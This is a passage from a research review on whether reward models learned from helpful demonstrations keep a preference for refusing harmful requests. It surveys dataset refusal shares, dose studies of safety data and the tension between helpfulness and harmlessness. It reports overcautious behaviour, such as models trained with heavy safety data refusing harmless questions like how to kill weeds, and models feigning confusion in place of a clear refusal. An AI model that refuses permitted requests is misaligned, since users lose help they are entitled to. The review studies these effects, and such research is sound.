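However, the Bradley–Terry reward had little safety preference to lose. The total could also hide some changes in the subsets, because a reward that favored compliance more would do worse on harmful prompts and better on harmless ones. But with the published weights, it would take a 19-point rise on the harmless prompts to offset a 5-point fall on the prompts that call for a safe answer.

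The mathematics of AIHF also shows how helpful demonstrations could drown out a safety preference. Li and colleagues work through a case with two possible answers, in which $\beta = 1$ and every demonstration and every preference pair counts equally. The policy that is optimal for the learned reward then gives the first answer the probability

$$\pi(y_1) = \frac{\text{demonstrations of } y_1 \;+\; \text{pairs that } y_1 \text{ wins}}{\text{all demonstrations} \;+\; \text{all pairs}}.$$

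In the paper's example, the demonstrations show each answer 50 times, and the first answer wins 6 of 10 pairs. The pairs alone would give the first answer a probability of 60%, but adding the demonstrations lowers it to 56/110, or about 51%. The paper presents this as an advantage, because ten pairs are a noisy sample and the two answers are in fact equally good.

The same averaging looks less attractive if the two answers are a refusal and a dangerous reply. Suppose 208 demonstrations all comply and 61 preference pairs all favour refusing, the same proportions as in the UltraChat experiment. The pairs alone would make refusal certain. Adding the demonstrations lowers the probability of refusal to 61/269, or about 23%, so the reward ranks compliance higher.

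This averaging happens only if the reward model treats all prompts alike. If it can tell the harmful prompts in the preference pairs from the harmless ones in the demonstrations, each dataset determines the reward on its own prompts. The UltraFeedback preference pairs used in AIHF apparently didn't teach a strong safety preference to begin with, so AIHF's Safety score is not a good test of which of these happens in a real reward model.

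### A helpfulness score for harmlessness data

Li and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where many of the preferred answers do avoid harm. They used 10,000 preferred answers as demonstrations and added either 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs. With a 1-billion-parameter policy and 5,000 pairs, the AIHF policy's answers scored 1.17 on average, compared with 0.71 for a policy trained with the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward training and reinforcement learning. With 10,000 pairs, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90.

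The scores are not good evidence of safety, because they came from the Beaver project's reward model for helpfulness. When RewardBench tested a helpfulness reward model from the same project, the model ranked the refusal higher for only 3 of 100 dangerous prompts. A policy that had become more willing to answer dangerous questions might therefore have scored just as well, or better.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call it well known that demonstrations alone cannot reveal precise human preferences, especially in safety-related tasks, where the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions has to be exact. They write this in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, an earlier version of the same work, and the later version keeps the sentence.

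The argument is plausible because a demonstration shows one acceptable answer but not how much further the demonstrator could have gone before the answer became unacceptable. However, the main support cited for it is a 2021 robotics paper on inferring rewards under safety constraints, used as evidence that too few demonstrations can lead to large errors in new situations. The RewardBench table presented with the argument doesn't test it, because none of the table's three rewards was learned from demonstrations alone.

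### Rewards from UltraChat alone

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use maximum-likelihood IRL without preference pairs to train one model on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat. They test the inferred rewards on held-out preference pairs and on RewardBench. They conclude that a reward inferred from demonstrations alone is good at judging the quality of answers and beats the implicit reward from SPIN, the self-play method described earlier.

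The later tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes the UltraChat set-up in more detail. The policy and the reward both start from the fine-tuned Mistral model that AIHF used. The tutorial then compares three rewards on RewardBench:

- the explicit reward that IRL trained
- the log-ratio between the SPIN-trained model and the fine-tuned model
- the plain log-probability of an answer under the fine-tuned model.

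The explicit reward was the most accurate. The tutorial shows the accuracies in a chart but discusses only the overall result, noting that the evaluation focused on categories relevant to language understanding and generation. The discussion doesn't mention safety.

That is a pity, because this set-up is unusually clean. The pre-trained model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, was further trained only on UltraChat before IRL, so any preference for safe answers would have to come from pre-training or UltraChat, not from preference training. The third reward in the list is also the same as an endogenous reward, apart from a term that doesn't affect rankings. Its score on harmful prompts would help to show how much of an endogenous reward's safety depends on earlier preference training.

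The theory in the 2025 paper doesn't establish whether the inferred reward keeps safety preferences either. Zeng and colleagues prove that the objective computed from a finite set of demonstrations is close to the ideal one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}|}$. But both objectives are averages over the same distribution of prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request, a serious mistake on those requests changes the average by only a thousandth of the mistake's size.

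Tests of the trained policies are no more informative about harm. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, the average score rose from 5.37 for the fine-tuned model to 6.60 after two rounds of IRL, according to the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round and then fell to 3.29. The questions cover writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding and two areas of general knowledge, so a model could do well on all of them and still explain how to build a bomb.

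Most of the other work on these methods has the same gap. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li and colleagues tested their UltraChat models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. The leaderboard's closest thing to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Their experiment on Anthropic's data comes closer to answering this question, because some of the demonstrations avoided harm. But it pools the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so a large log-probability gap on the helpfulness pairs could hide a zero or negative gap on the harmlessness pairs.

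The results described earlier from the two October 2025 papers on log-ratio rewards, *Self-Rewarding PPO* and *Beyond Imitation*, all come from tests of general ability, so they don't show what happens to safety. The lack of safety results matters more for log-ratio rewards than for most others, because log-ratio rewards can favour a drop in refusals that fine-tuning caused by accident.

### Rewards that do prefer safe answers

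In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues report that the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 91.2% on the Safety portion of RM-Bench. This is the best Safety score for a reward that needed no preference pairs of its own.

The same model did worse when prompted to act as a judge. Its accuracy on safety was 86.4% when the score was the probability of the word "Yes" in reply to a question about whether the answer was correct, 80.4% when it compared two answers directly, and 75.5% when it rated them one at a time. So the probabilities the model gives to answers reflected a preference for safety more reliably than its stated judgements did.

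Always preferring refusal could not explain the 91.2% score, because more than a third of RM-Bench's safety prompts call for an answer. Whether the benchmark pools the prompts or averages the two groups' accuracies, a score that high requires at least 82% accuracy on the prompts that call for a refusal and at least 75% on the others.

A taste for short answers, which would favour refusals, doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Over the whole of RM-Bench, the reward was right in 86.9% of the easy comparisons, where the better answer has the richer style, and in only 49.4% of the hard ones, where the worse answer does. A reward that liked short, plain answers should show the opposite pattern. (These figures pool all categories, so refusals could be an exception.)

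The safety preference therefore looks real, but it may come from the Qwen model's earlier preference training, so the result doesn't show that helpful demonstrations would have been enough to produce it.

The preference may also vary with the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, so one number may not describe it well. Li and colleagues found that changing this prompt can change the endogenous reward a great deal. The reward matched academic preferences 76.9% of the time with a prompt written for academic users, but only 30.4% of the time with one written for entertainment. Their experiment covered four subject areas and did not test safety, but a prompt that stressed doing whatever the user wants might well lower the scores of refusals.

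*InverseRLignment* provides the most direct evidence that rewards inferred from demonstrations can favor harmless answers. Sun and van der Schaar set up two tasks from Anthropic's data, Harmless and Helpful, and used GPT-4 to write demonstrations for each. They trained GPT-2, an old and small model, on Harmless and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on Helpful. Their reward came from a classifier that distinguished the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's.

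GPT-4 then judged the answers that each reward selected in best-of-N sampling. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named side won, tied or lost.

| Task | Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Demonstration-derived reward vs fine-tuned model | 67.7 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Harmless | Preference-trained reward vs fine-tuned model | 48.6 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
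| Harmless | Demonstration-derived vs preference-trained reward | 42.2 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Helpful | Demonstration-derived reward vs fine-tuned model | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Helpful | Preference-trained reward vs fine-tuned model | 94.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Helpful | Demonstration-derived vs preference-trained reward | 31.8 | 29.8 | 38.3 |

On the Harmless task, the reward inferred from demonstrations beat the reward from preference pairs, winning 65% of the comparisons, excluding ties. On the Helpful task, it won 45%. If inferring a reward from demonstrations were bad for safety in itself, we would expect the opposite pattern.

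However, the conditions were favourable. The Harmless demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to prompts from a harmlessness dataset, so they mainly demonstrated harm avoidance, even though a content filter had blocked many of the responses. GPT-2 had no safety training, which presumably made its answers useful contrast samples. GPT-4 also judged the results, which may have favoured the reward learned from its own answers over the one learned from human labels.

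The Harmless task also allows only a limited range of responses, as Sun and van der Schaar point out. With supervised fine-tuning alone, GPT-2 scored higher on it than GPT-4, according to the reward models they used for evaluation. (The filter had also stopped GPT-4 from answering some of the test prompts, which may have lowered its score.) A reward that learned to recognise a few standard ways of declining could do well on this task and still fail on requests where the safe answer is more complicated.

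Other work infers rewards from models instead of datasets. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), whose work Wiliński and colleagues discuss, applied max-margin IRL to models that had already undergone alignment training to make them less toxic, and recovered rewards related to toxicity. Max-margin IRL searches for a reward that scores the observed behaviour above the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Because these models had been trained to avoid toxic text, their behaviour provided many examples of the preference that the reward had to capture.

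The main experiment also gave PARED plenty of harm avoidance to learn from, since Wiliński and colleagues drew half of the prompts from harmlessness sources. However, their main results give win rates by audience rather than by source. The 91.5% win rate for children is encouraging, because a judge would hopefully penalise answers that are unsafe for a child. But that figure combines ordinary questions with harmful ones, and the judge was choosing the better answer overall.

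### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies the share of demonstrations that avoid harm and then scores the inferred rewards by category. The AIHF reward's 64% and the endogenous reward's 91% come from different benchmarks, base models, training data and methods, so comparing them provides almost no evidence about coverage.

A small version of the experiment would need hardly any new data. From PARED's 4,000 demonstrations, a researcher could infer one reward from 2,000 drawn only from helpfulness sources and another from 2,000 drawn evenly from helpfulness and harmlessness sources. PARED's weights are readable, so the comparison would also show whether the harmlessness score has a smaller weight in the first reward. But because another language model supplies that score, a good result would be little evidence about a reward that has to learn about safety without one.

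Another easy test would be to use a reward inferred from the Helpful demonstrations in *InverseRLignment* to choose between answers to the Harmless prompts. The researcher would first have to train both rewards on the same language model, since GPT-2 and Gemma differ in much more than their demonstrations.

The full version of the experiment could start from a model that has only been pre-trained, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. One author, human or model, would write 20,000 helpful demonstrations. The researcher would then create five datasets by replacing 0, 20, 200, 1,000 or 4,000 of these with demonstrations that decline a harmful request or avoid the harm while answering it, and infer a reward from each dataset. Repeating the experiment with an instruction-tuned model would show how much the starting model's safety training makes up for a lack of safety demonstrations.

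Models fine-tuned on the five datasets will refuse at different rates, so if each supplies its own contrast samples, those samples will vary along with the demonstrations. One solution is to run the experiment twice, first with contrast samples from the same saved model throughout and then with fresh ones from each policy as it trains. The first run isolates the effect of the demonstrations, and the second is closer to what developers would do. Log-ratio and log-probability rewards don't use separate contrast samples, so they need only one run.

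The experiment also needs a comparison with preference pairs. For each dataset, the researcher could keep the prompts and good answers, pair each good answer with a worse one (a dangerous one for harmful prompts), and train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. If both kinds of reward lost their safety preference at the same coverage, the cause would mainly be the choice of prompts, not the use of demonstrations. If the demonstration-derived reward lost it sooner, the lack of bad answers in the demonstrations would be the likely cause.

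Finally, the researcher would have to report results on harmful and harmless prompts separately and repeat the training several times. RewardBench has 354 prompts in the three subsets where the chosen answer is a refusal. If a reward is right about half the time, the choice of prompts alone makes its score on those subsets uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. A single run per dataset could reveal a collapse but could easily miss a gradual decline.

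## How much harm avoidance do demonstration datasets contain, and how much is enough?

The experiment outlined above would vary the share of demonstrations that avoid harm from 0% to 20%. Nobody seems to have published where most widely used demonstration datasets fall in that range. Several researchers have varied the amount of safety data, and a few hundred examples were often enough to make a fine-tuned model much safer. But nearly all of their evidence is about policies, and whether it applies to inferred rewards depends on how those rewards are computed.

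### What the datasets contain

UltraChat supplied the demonstrations for much of the work on inferred rewards. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it without questions from real users, as they describe in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. They asked ChatGPT for 30 broad topics, then for 30 to 50 subtopics of each, then for questions about every subtopic. ChatGPT also wrote questions about 10,000 things that appear often in Wikipedia, instructions for 20 kinds of writing, and tasks based on passages from the web. One copy of ChatGPT then played the user while another answered. This produced 1,468,352 dialogues in three groups: questions about the world, creative writing, and help with existing text. No group covers safety, and the paper doesn't count refusals.

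The version with about 200,000 dialogues comes from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*. They first trained a model on all of UltraChat and found that it began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then corrected the data's capitalisation and applied filters that favoured helpfulness and removed these replies. They say their work doesn't consider safety, and they don't count refusals.

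No Robots consists of 10,000 demonstrations by skilled human annotators. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists ten categories, from text generation (4,560 examples) to information extraction (190), and none is about safety. Some of the 850 chat examples may decline a harmful request, but the card gives no count of refusals.

Two other datasets do come with counts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 demonstrations, 13 of which respond to toxic or malicious prompts. They wrote these responses by hand, declining all or part of each request and explaining why. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for training chat models, lists the source of every prompt in its fine-tuning data.

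| Dataset | Demonstrations | Safety content counted in the documentation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1,468,352 | No count | Unknown |
| UltraChat 200k | About 200,000 | No count | Unknown |
| No Robots | 10,000 | No count | Unknown |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 13 refusals or partial refusals | 1.3% |
| Tulu 3 | 939,344 | 110,983 safety and non-compliance prompts | 11.8% |

The Tulu 3 figure counts prompts, many of which don't call for a refusal on safety grounds because they are harmless, incomplete or impossible to answer. But the mixture also includes 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4, which may contain more refusals that nobody counted.

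*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) cites a collection of 10,166 real conversations with the Vicuna chatbot, of which 7.1% were toxic. If that rate is typical, LIMA has a much smaller share of harmful prompts than a public chatbot receives.

Searching for phrases such as "I can't" would give a poor estimate of harm avoidance, because it would also find refusals that have nothing to do with harm. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish requests a model *should not* fulfil from those it *cannot*, such as a request for an image when it can only produce text. They labelled more than 8,600 examples from public training datasets, using a taxonomy of 16 categories. But they found the examples by starting from known refusals and repeatedly searching for similar text, which is a good way to collect refusals but doesn't show how common they are. They say little is known about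 what training datasets of this kind contain, partly because most are proprietary.

A rough count would take little work for public demonstration datasets. If someone read 1,000 random UltraChat dialogues and found 10 that avoided harm, the true share would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

### How refusals disappear

Much of the loss happens before anyone writes an answer, because dataset builders choose prompts that have good answers. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their demonstrations from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, keeping only questions whose top answer scored at least 10. Another 200 were wikiHow how-to articles, with the title as the prompt. A request that every decent person would refuse is unlikely to pass this kind of selection. UltraChat's method has a similar effect, since a safety-trained model asked to write questions about everyday topics will rarely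 produce a request for help with a crime.

Filters can then remove refusals that did get in. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5's safe response to a request for a burglary guide began "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model" and was under 300 characters long. LIMA's filter for Stack Exchange answers removed anything shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person, so it would have rejected this response on both counts. LIMA's 13 handwritten refusals didn't have to pass this filter. GPT-3.5 also wrote UltraChat's answers, so the *Zephyr* filters, which targeted the model's remarks about itself, may have removed refusals along with pointless disclaimers.

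Removing training prompts that overlap with evaluations, a precaution against inflated test scores, can also remove examples of harm avoidance. The Tulu 3 team deleted 5.4% of its dataset of GPT-4 conversations because of overlap with safety tests. Many of the deleted prompts were presumably harmful requests. The team had separate safety data to make up for the loss, but a developer who relied on ordinary conversations for examples of refusals might have no such replacement.

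Quality scores can also penalize refusals. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback cover instruction-following as well as honesty and helpfulness, and Tunstall and colleagues treated the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one. Even an honest refusal will tend to lose points for not following the instruction. A developer could easily use the same scores to choose demonstrations.

The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem either. Zhou and colleagues tested their Stack Exchange filters by training one model on filtered answers and another on unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's answers about half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale. This is good evidence that the filters improve ordinary answers, but a helpfulness test can't show whether they also remove safe behaviour.

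### How much safety data a policy needs

The smallest set of harm-avoidance demonstrations with a published test is the 13 examples in LIMA's training data. The model, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that had only been pre-trained before, responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It sometimes refused openly improper requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the bad intent was only implied.

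Zhou and colleagues believe a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it style. If so, 13 refusals could be enough to bring out caution the model had already learned. However, they didn't train a version without those 13 examples, so nobody knows how much they mattered. Ten prompts are also too few for a precise estimate, since six safe answers out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

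Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of adding 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The prompts for these demonstrations came from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture, and the results were very similar across the three models.

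Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety demonstrations (about 0.5% of the training mixture) began to reduce harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) reduced it substantially. Standard tests of ability showed no clear loss at any amount of safety data. But with 2,000 safety demonstrations (9.1%), the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

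The form of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Models trained to refuse malicious questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with malicious instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained to refuse such instructions. Two datasets with the same share of refusals can therefore have quite different effects.

The Tulu 3 experiments did the reverse, removing safety data. Starting from a pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the team fine-tuned one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without its safety sets. Without them, the average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other results hardly changed. General knowledge, for example, went from 62.1 to 62.0, and helpfulness, measured by AlpacaEval 2, stayed at 12.4. The hypothesis predicts a similar pattern for rewards, but these results are for a policy.

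Even without its safety sets, the Tulu 3 model was much safer than a model fine-tuned on another public mixture, RLHFlow SFT V2, which scored 43.5 on the same tests. One possible reason is that the remaining Tulu 3 data included many answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have contained refusals and other cautious behaviour. Removing everything labelled "safety" from a dataset may not remove all its examples of harm avoidance.

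Tulu 3 also had a larger share of safety prompts than the mixture that made LLaMA overcautious. The harmless prompts in its safety data may explain the different result. *Tulu 3* reports that adding contrasting examples, where the right response is to comply, helped prevent over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that a lack of such examples had made LLaMA overcautious. There is probably no single correct percentage, because how much safety data a model can take without becoming overcautious depends on what else in its training teaches it when to help.

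These studies used models from 2023 and 2024. More recent work suggests that the results also depend on who wrote the demonstrations and which model learns from them. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three safety datasets and scored it from 0 to 1 on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. Only STAR-1 led to consistent improvements, while SafeChain lowered the score for explicit content from 0.52 to 0.49.

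STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's average score by 0.39, but raised that of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite was safer to begin with, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the DeepSeek model ended up ahead of it. Jia and colleagues think STAR-1 helped the DeepSeek model more because a larger DeepSeek model wrote it, in a style that already suited the smaller one. They found supporting evidence that the DeepSeek model gave the less predictable parts of the text a higher probability than Granite did. An amount of safety data that works for one model may therefore do very little for another.

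### How harmless data can weaken refusals

If a model already refuses harmful requests, fine-tuning it on harmless data without refusals can make it refuse less often. As described earlier, Cao and colleagues found this in many of their models and traced it to the internal states just before the answer begins. A natural explanation is that everyday instructions teach a model to start every reply by doing the task, though their results don't prove this.

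Jia and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which training on safety demonstrations often made their models worse at science and mathematics. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite earlier abilities. They also compared the original DeepSeek model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size and architecture. On AttaQ's questions about deception, the DeepSeek model scored 0.35 and the Qwen model 0.91. The two models had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, but it shows that a model can be trained to reason well and still handle harmful requests badly.

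When a policy forgets to refuse harmful requests, this matters for inferred rewards because developers often use the same demonstrations first to fine-tune the policy and then to infer the reward. If the demonstrations contain no harmful prompts, they may weaken the policy's refusals in the first step and provide no evidence in the second that refusals should be rewarded. If they contain some harmful prompts, the weakened policy could help with reward inference, because it will write more unsafe samples to contrast with the demonstrations.

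### From policies to rewards

These dose studies measured how often a policy behaves safely. None of them inferred a reward from the demonstrations, so they did not measure how well a reward distinguishes safe from unsafe behavior. The assumptions needed to draw conclusions about one from the other depend on the type of reward.

A log-probability reward, such as the endogenous reward, comes straight from the policy, but it can prefer refusals even when the policy usually complies. Suppose a policy complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, spread evenly over a million different detailed answers, and refuses 10% of the time, spread evenly over ten short refusals. Each refusal has a probability of 1%, while each compliant answer has a probability of 0.00009%, so the reward would rank every refusal above every compliant answer. To apply a dose study to this kind of reward, a researcher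 would have to compare the probabilities of particular answers as well as count refusals.

A log-ratio reward depends on how much the policy changed. Safety data helps if it makes refusals more likely than they were in the earlier model, so the researcher needs to measure both models. As a rough example, the Tulu 3 team followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which defines a log-ratio reward. The 8B model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4 to 33.5, while its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. If the fall means that safe answers became less likely, the reward must on average have favoured unsafe answers on some of the test prompts. The safety score fell even though about 15% of the pool of prompts for this stage, a fairly large share, came from the safety sets.

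For a discriminator or an explicit reward from maximum-likelihood IRL, the dataset needs harmful prompts, and the contrast samples need to include unsafe answers to them. LLaMA without safety data would be a good source of these answers, since it responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. In the earlier worked example, harmful prompts had to make up 5.9% of the dataset before the reward preferred refusals after one step. If the policy refused only 12% of harmful prompts instead of 60%, that share would fall to about 2.8%. Bianchi and colleagues found a large effect on policies at a similar share, but the worked example's other numbers are invented, so the match may be a coincidence.

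In the same study, Bianchi and colleagues trained a reward model to measure harm, using people's ratings of conversations rather than demonstrations. The ratings ran from 0 for no harm to 4 for a great deal. All the conversations came from attempts to provoke harmful replies, and the model rated helpful, harmless answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. The problem went away when they trained a second version with 2,000 added helpful examples labelled as harmless.

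A scorer trained only on dangerous conversations was wrong about ordinary ones, and adding ordinary examples fixed it. This makes the reverse hypothesis more plausible, that a reward trained only on ordinary conversations could misjudge dangerous ones. It isn't direct evidence of a wrong ranking, though, because the scorer might have rated every answer to an ordinary prompt too harshly and still put the answers in the right order.

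### When a reward has safety data and still gets pairs wrong

Including plenty of safety examples in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn from them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The first was trained on comparisons of web-based answers, summaries and responses to instructions. The second was also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contains 160,800 preference pairs.

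GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer in Anthropic's data for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, helpful or eloquent. The audit then fitted a regression to each reward model's scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $t$ is a conversation from pair $i$, $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the conversation has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for what the pair's two conversations have in common. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

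For harmlessness, the imprint rose from −0.85 in the first version to 2.09 in the second. The first reward model, trained on general-purpose comparisons without Anthropic's safety data, tended to score harmless answers lower than harmful ones with otherwise similar features. This fits the hypothesis, although the reward was learned from preference pairs rather than demonstrations. Refusal was a separate feature, so the harmlessness figure excludes any effect of refusing on an answer's score.

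The second version clearly learned something about harmlessness, since it agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs in Anthropic's data, up from 57% for the first version. But it still misranked the other 26%, including 8% that the first version had ranked correctly. A model can therefore favor harmless answers strongly on average and still rank many pairs wrongly.

Some of those errors may lie in the data. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. The human labels on many of the misranked pairs may be mistaken or at least debatable. The 26% also covers helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it isn't an error rate for safety. (A model with the same name as the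 second version supplied the AttaQ scores for Jia and colleagues, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between those scores.)

Several studies of inferred rewards have used Anthropic's preferred answers as demonstrations, but Bianchi and colleagues point out that many responses in that data avoid harm without properly declining. In one example, the assistant is asked about the best time of day to rob a shop and replies, "I'm not familiar with stealing convenience store items." The same researchers found that MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included this collection, often responded to malicious instructions by saying it didn't understand the question. A reward inferred from such answers might favour feigned confusion over a clear refusal, even if every answer counted as harm avoidance.

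## Is the loss a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, or missing information?

When a reward scores a dangerous answer above a refusal, helpfulness and harmlessness may be in conflict, so that making the reward more accurate on one makes it less accurate on the other. It's also possible that a single reward could have captured both, but no training example showed how to treat a harmful request. If the problem is missing information, developers can collect more examples, but if the two aims conflict, they have to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

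### What each explanation predicts

In a real conflict, the two aims favour different answers to the same prompt. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a US senator's home address. No answer can both reveal the address and keep it private. The helpfulness score favours one answer, and the harmlessness score strongly favours another.

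Many disagreements are milder than this. The same paper scores two replies to someone who wants help with a phishing website. One is a bare refusal, and the other refuses but offers legitimate guidance. The second reply scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. If a developer adds the two scores together, the bare refusal wins only when harmlessness counts more than about 2.7 times as much as helpfulness. (The two scores may not share a scale, so that number is only an illustration.)

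A reward could in principle score 100% on both $S$ and $H$, because $S$ is measured on harmful prompts and $H$ on ordinary ones. Even a sharp conflict over the senator's address needn't affect how the reward ranks answers about bicycles.

If the aims conflict, adding safety data should lower $H$ as it raises $S$, and neither better data nor a larger model should prevent this. If information was missing, adding safety data should raise $S$ and barely change $H$. A third, intermediate possibility is interference, in which one reward could serve both aims, but a small model can't learn one without disrupting what it learned about the other. Interference should shrink as models grow, although it looks like a conflict in small ones.

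### What happened when Anthropic mixed the data

Bai and colleagues ran the classic version of this test in 2022. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the mixtures differed only in their proportions.

Rewards learned from only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. Rewards learned from a mixture did well on both. Bai and colleagues read the worse-than-chance result as evidence that the two aims are partly opposed.

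Missing information can explain a result below chance. A reward that had learned nothing applicable to harmful requests should get about half of the pairs right, but what a reward learns from ordinary prompts can also affect its scores on harmful ones. In the earlier worked example, a dataset without harmful prompts produced a reward that scored refusals slightly below compliance everywhere. A score below chance therefore shows that the lesson from ordinary prompts carries over in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show that a single reward can't favor both compliance on ordinary prompts and refusal on harmful ones.

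The effect of model size is also evidence against a deep conflict. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost only 1.5%. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. But when they mixed in comparisons of summaries, large models did just as well on everything, so the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't come only from learning two things at once.

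Separating the two kinds of request may take very little information. Bai and colleagues measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Without any harmful examples, this distance told harmful prompts from helpful ones with an AUC of about 85%. With only ten harmful examples, the AUC rose to 94%. (This is a detector of unusual requests, though, and it doesn't rank answers.)

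Some of the tension came from how Bai and colleagues collected the data. Crowdworkers trying to provoke the model chose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. The comparisons showed what to avoid but seldom what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. Some early policies learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that future workers choose the best answer instead.

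### A 2026 rerun with small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, 2026) repeated the comparison on Anthropic's public data with newer tests. They trained 54 reward models, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a more recent family of small models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last row is a simple average of their 17 helpfulness tests, which include some trick questions and some tests with more than two answers.

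| Test | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Refusals Offensive | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| 17 helpfulness tests | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.3 |

Rewards trained on helpfulness alone almost never scored a refusal above a dangerous answer, although these rewards were learned from preference pairs rather than demonstrations.

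The helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only rewards have nearly opposite preferences. On a hard set of everyday instructions, the helpfulness reward was right 95.6% of the time and the harmlessness reward 15.9%. On a set of trick questions where the worse answer looks helpful, they scored 23.5% and 74.3%. Both probably learned mostly to judge how forthcoming an answer is, with the helpfulness reward favoring forthcoming answers and the harmlessness reward penalizing them.

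Adding harmlessness data lowered scores on the helpfulness tests by about one point and raised accuracy on Should Refuse by almost 75 points. This is close to what we would expect if the problem were missing information. Accuracy on Should Respond fell by 27 points, which doesn't fit as well, but missing data could explain this too. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons came from attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so they presumably contain few harmless requests that use alarming words.

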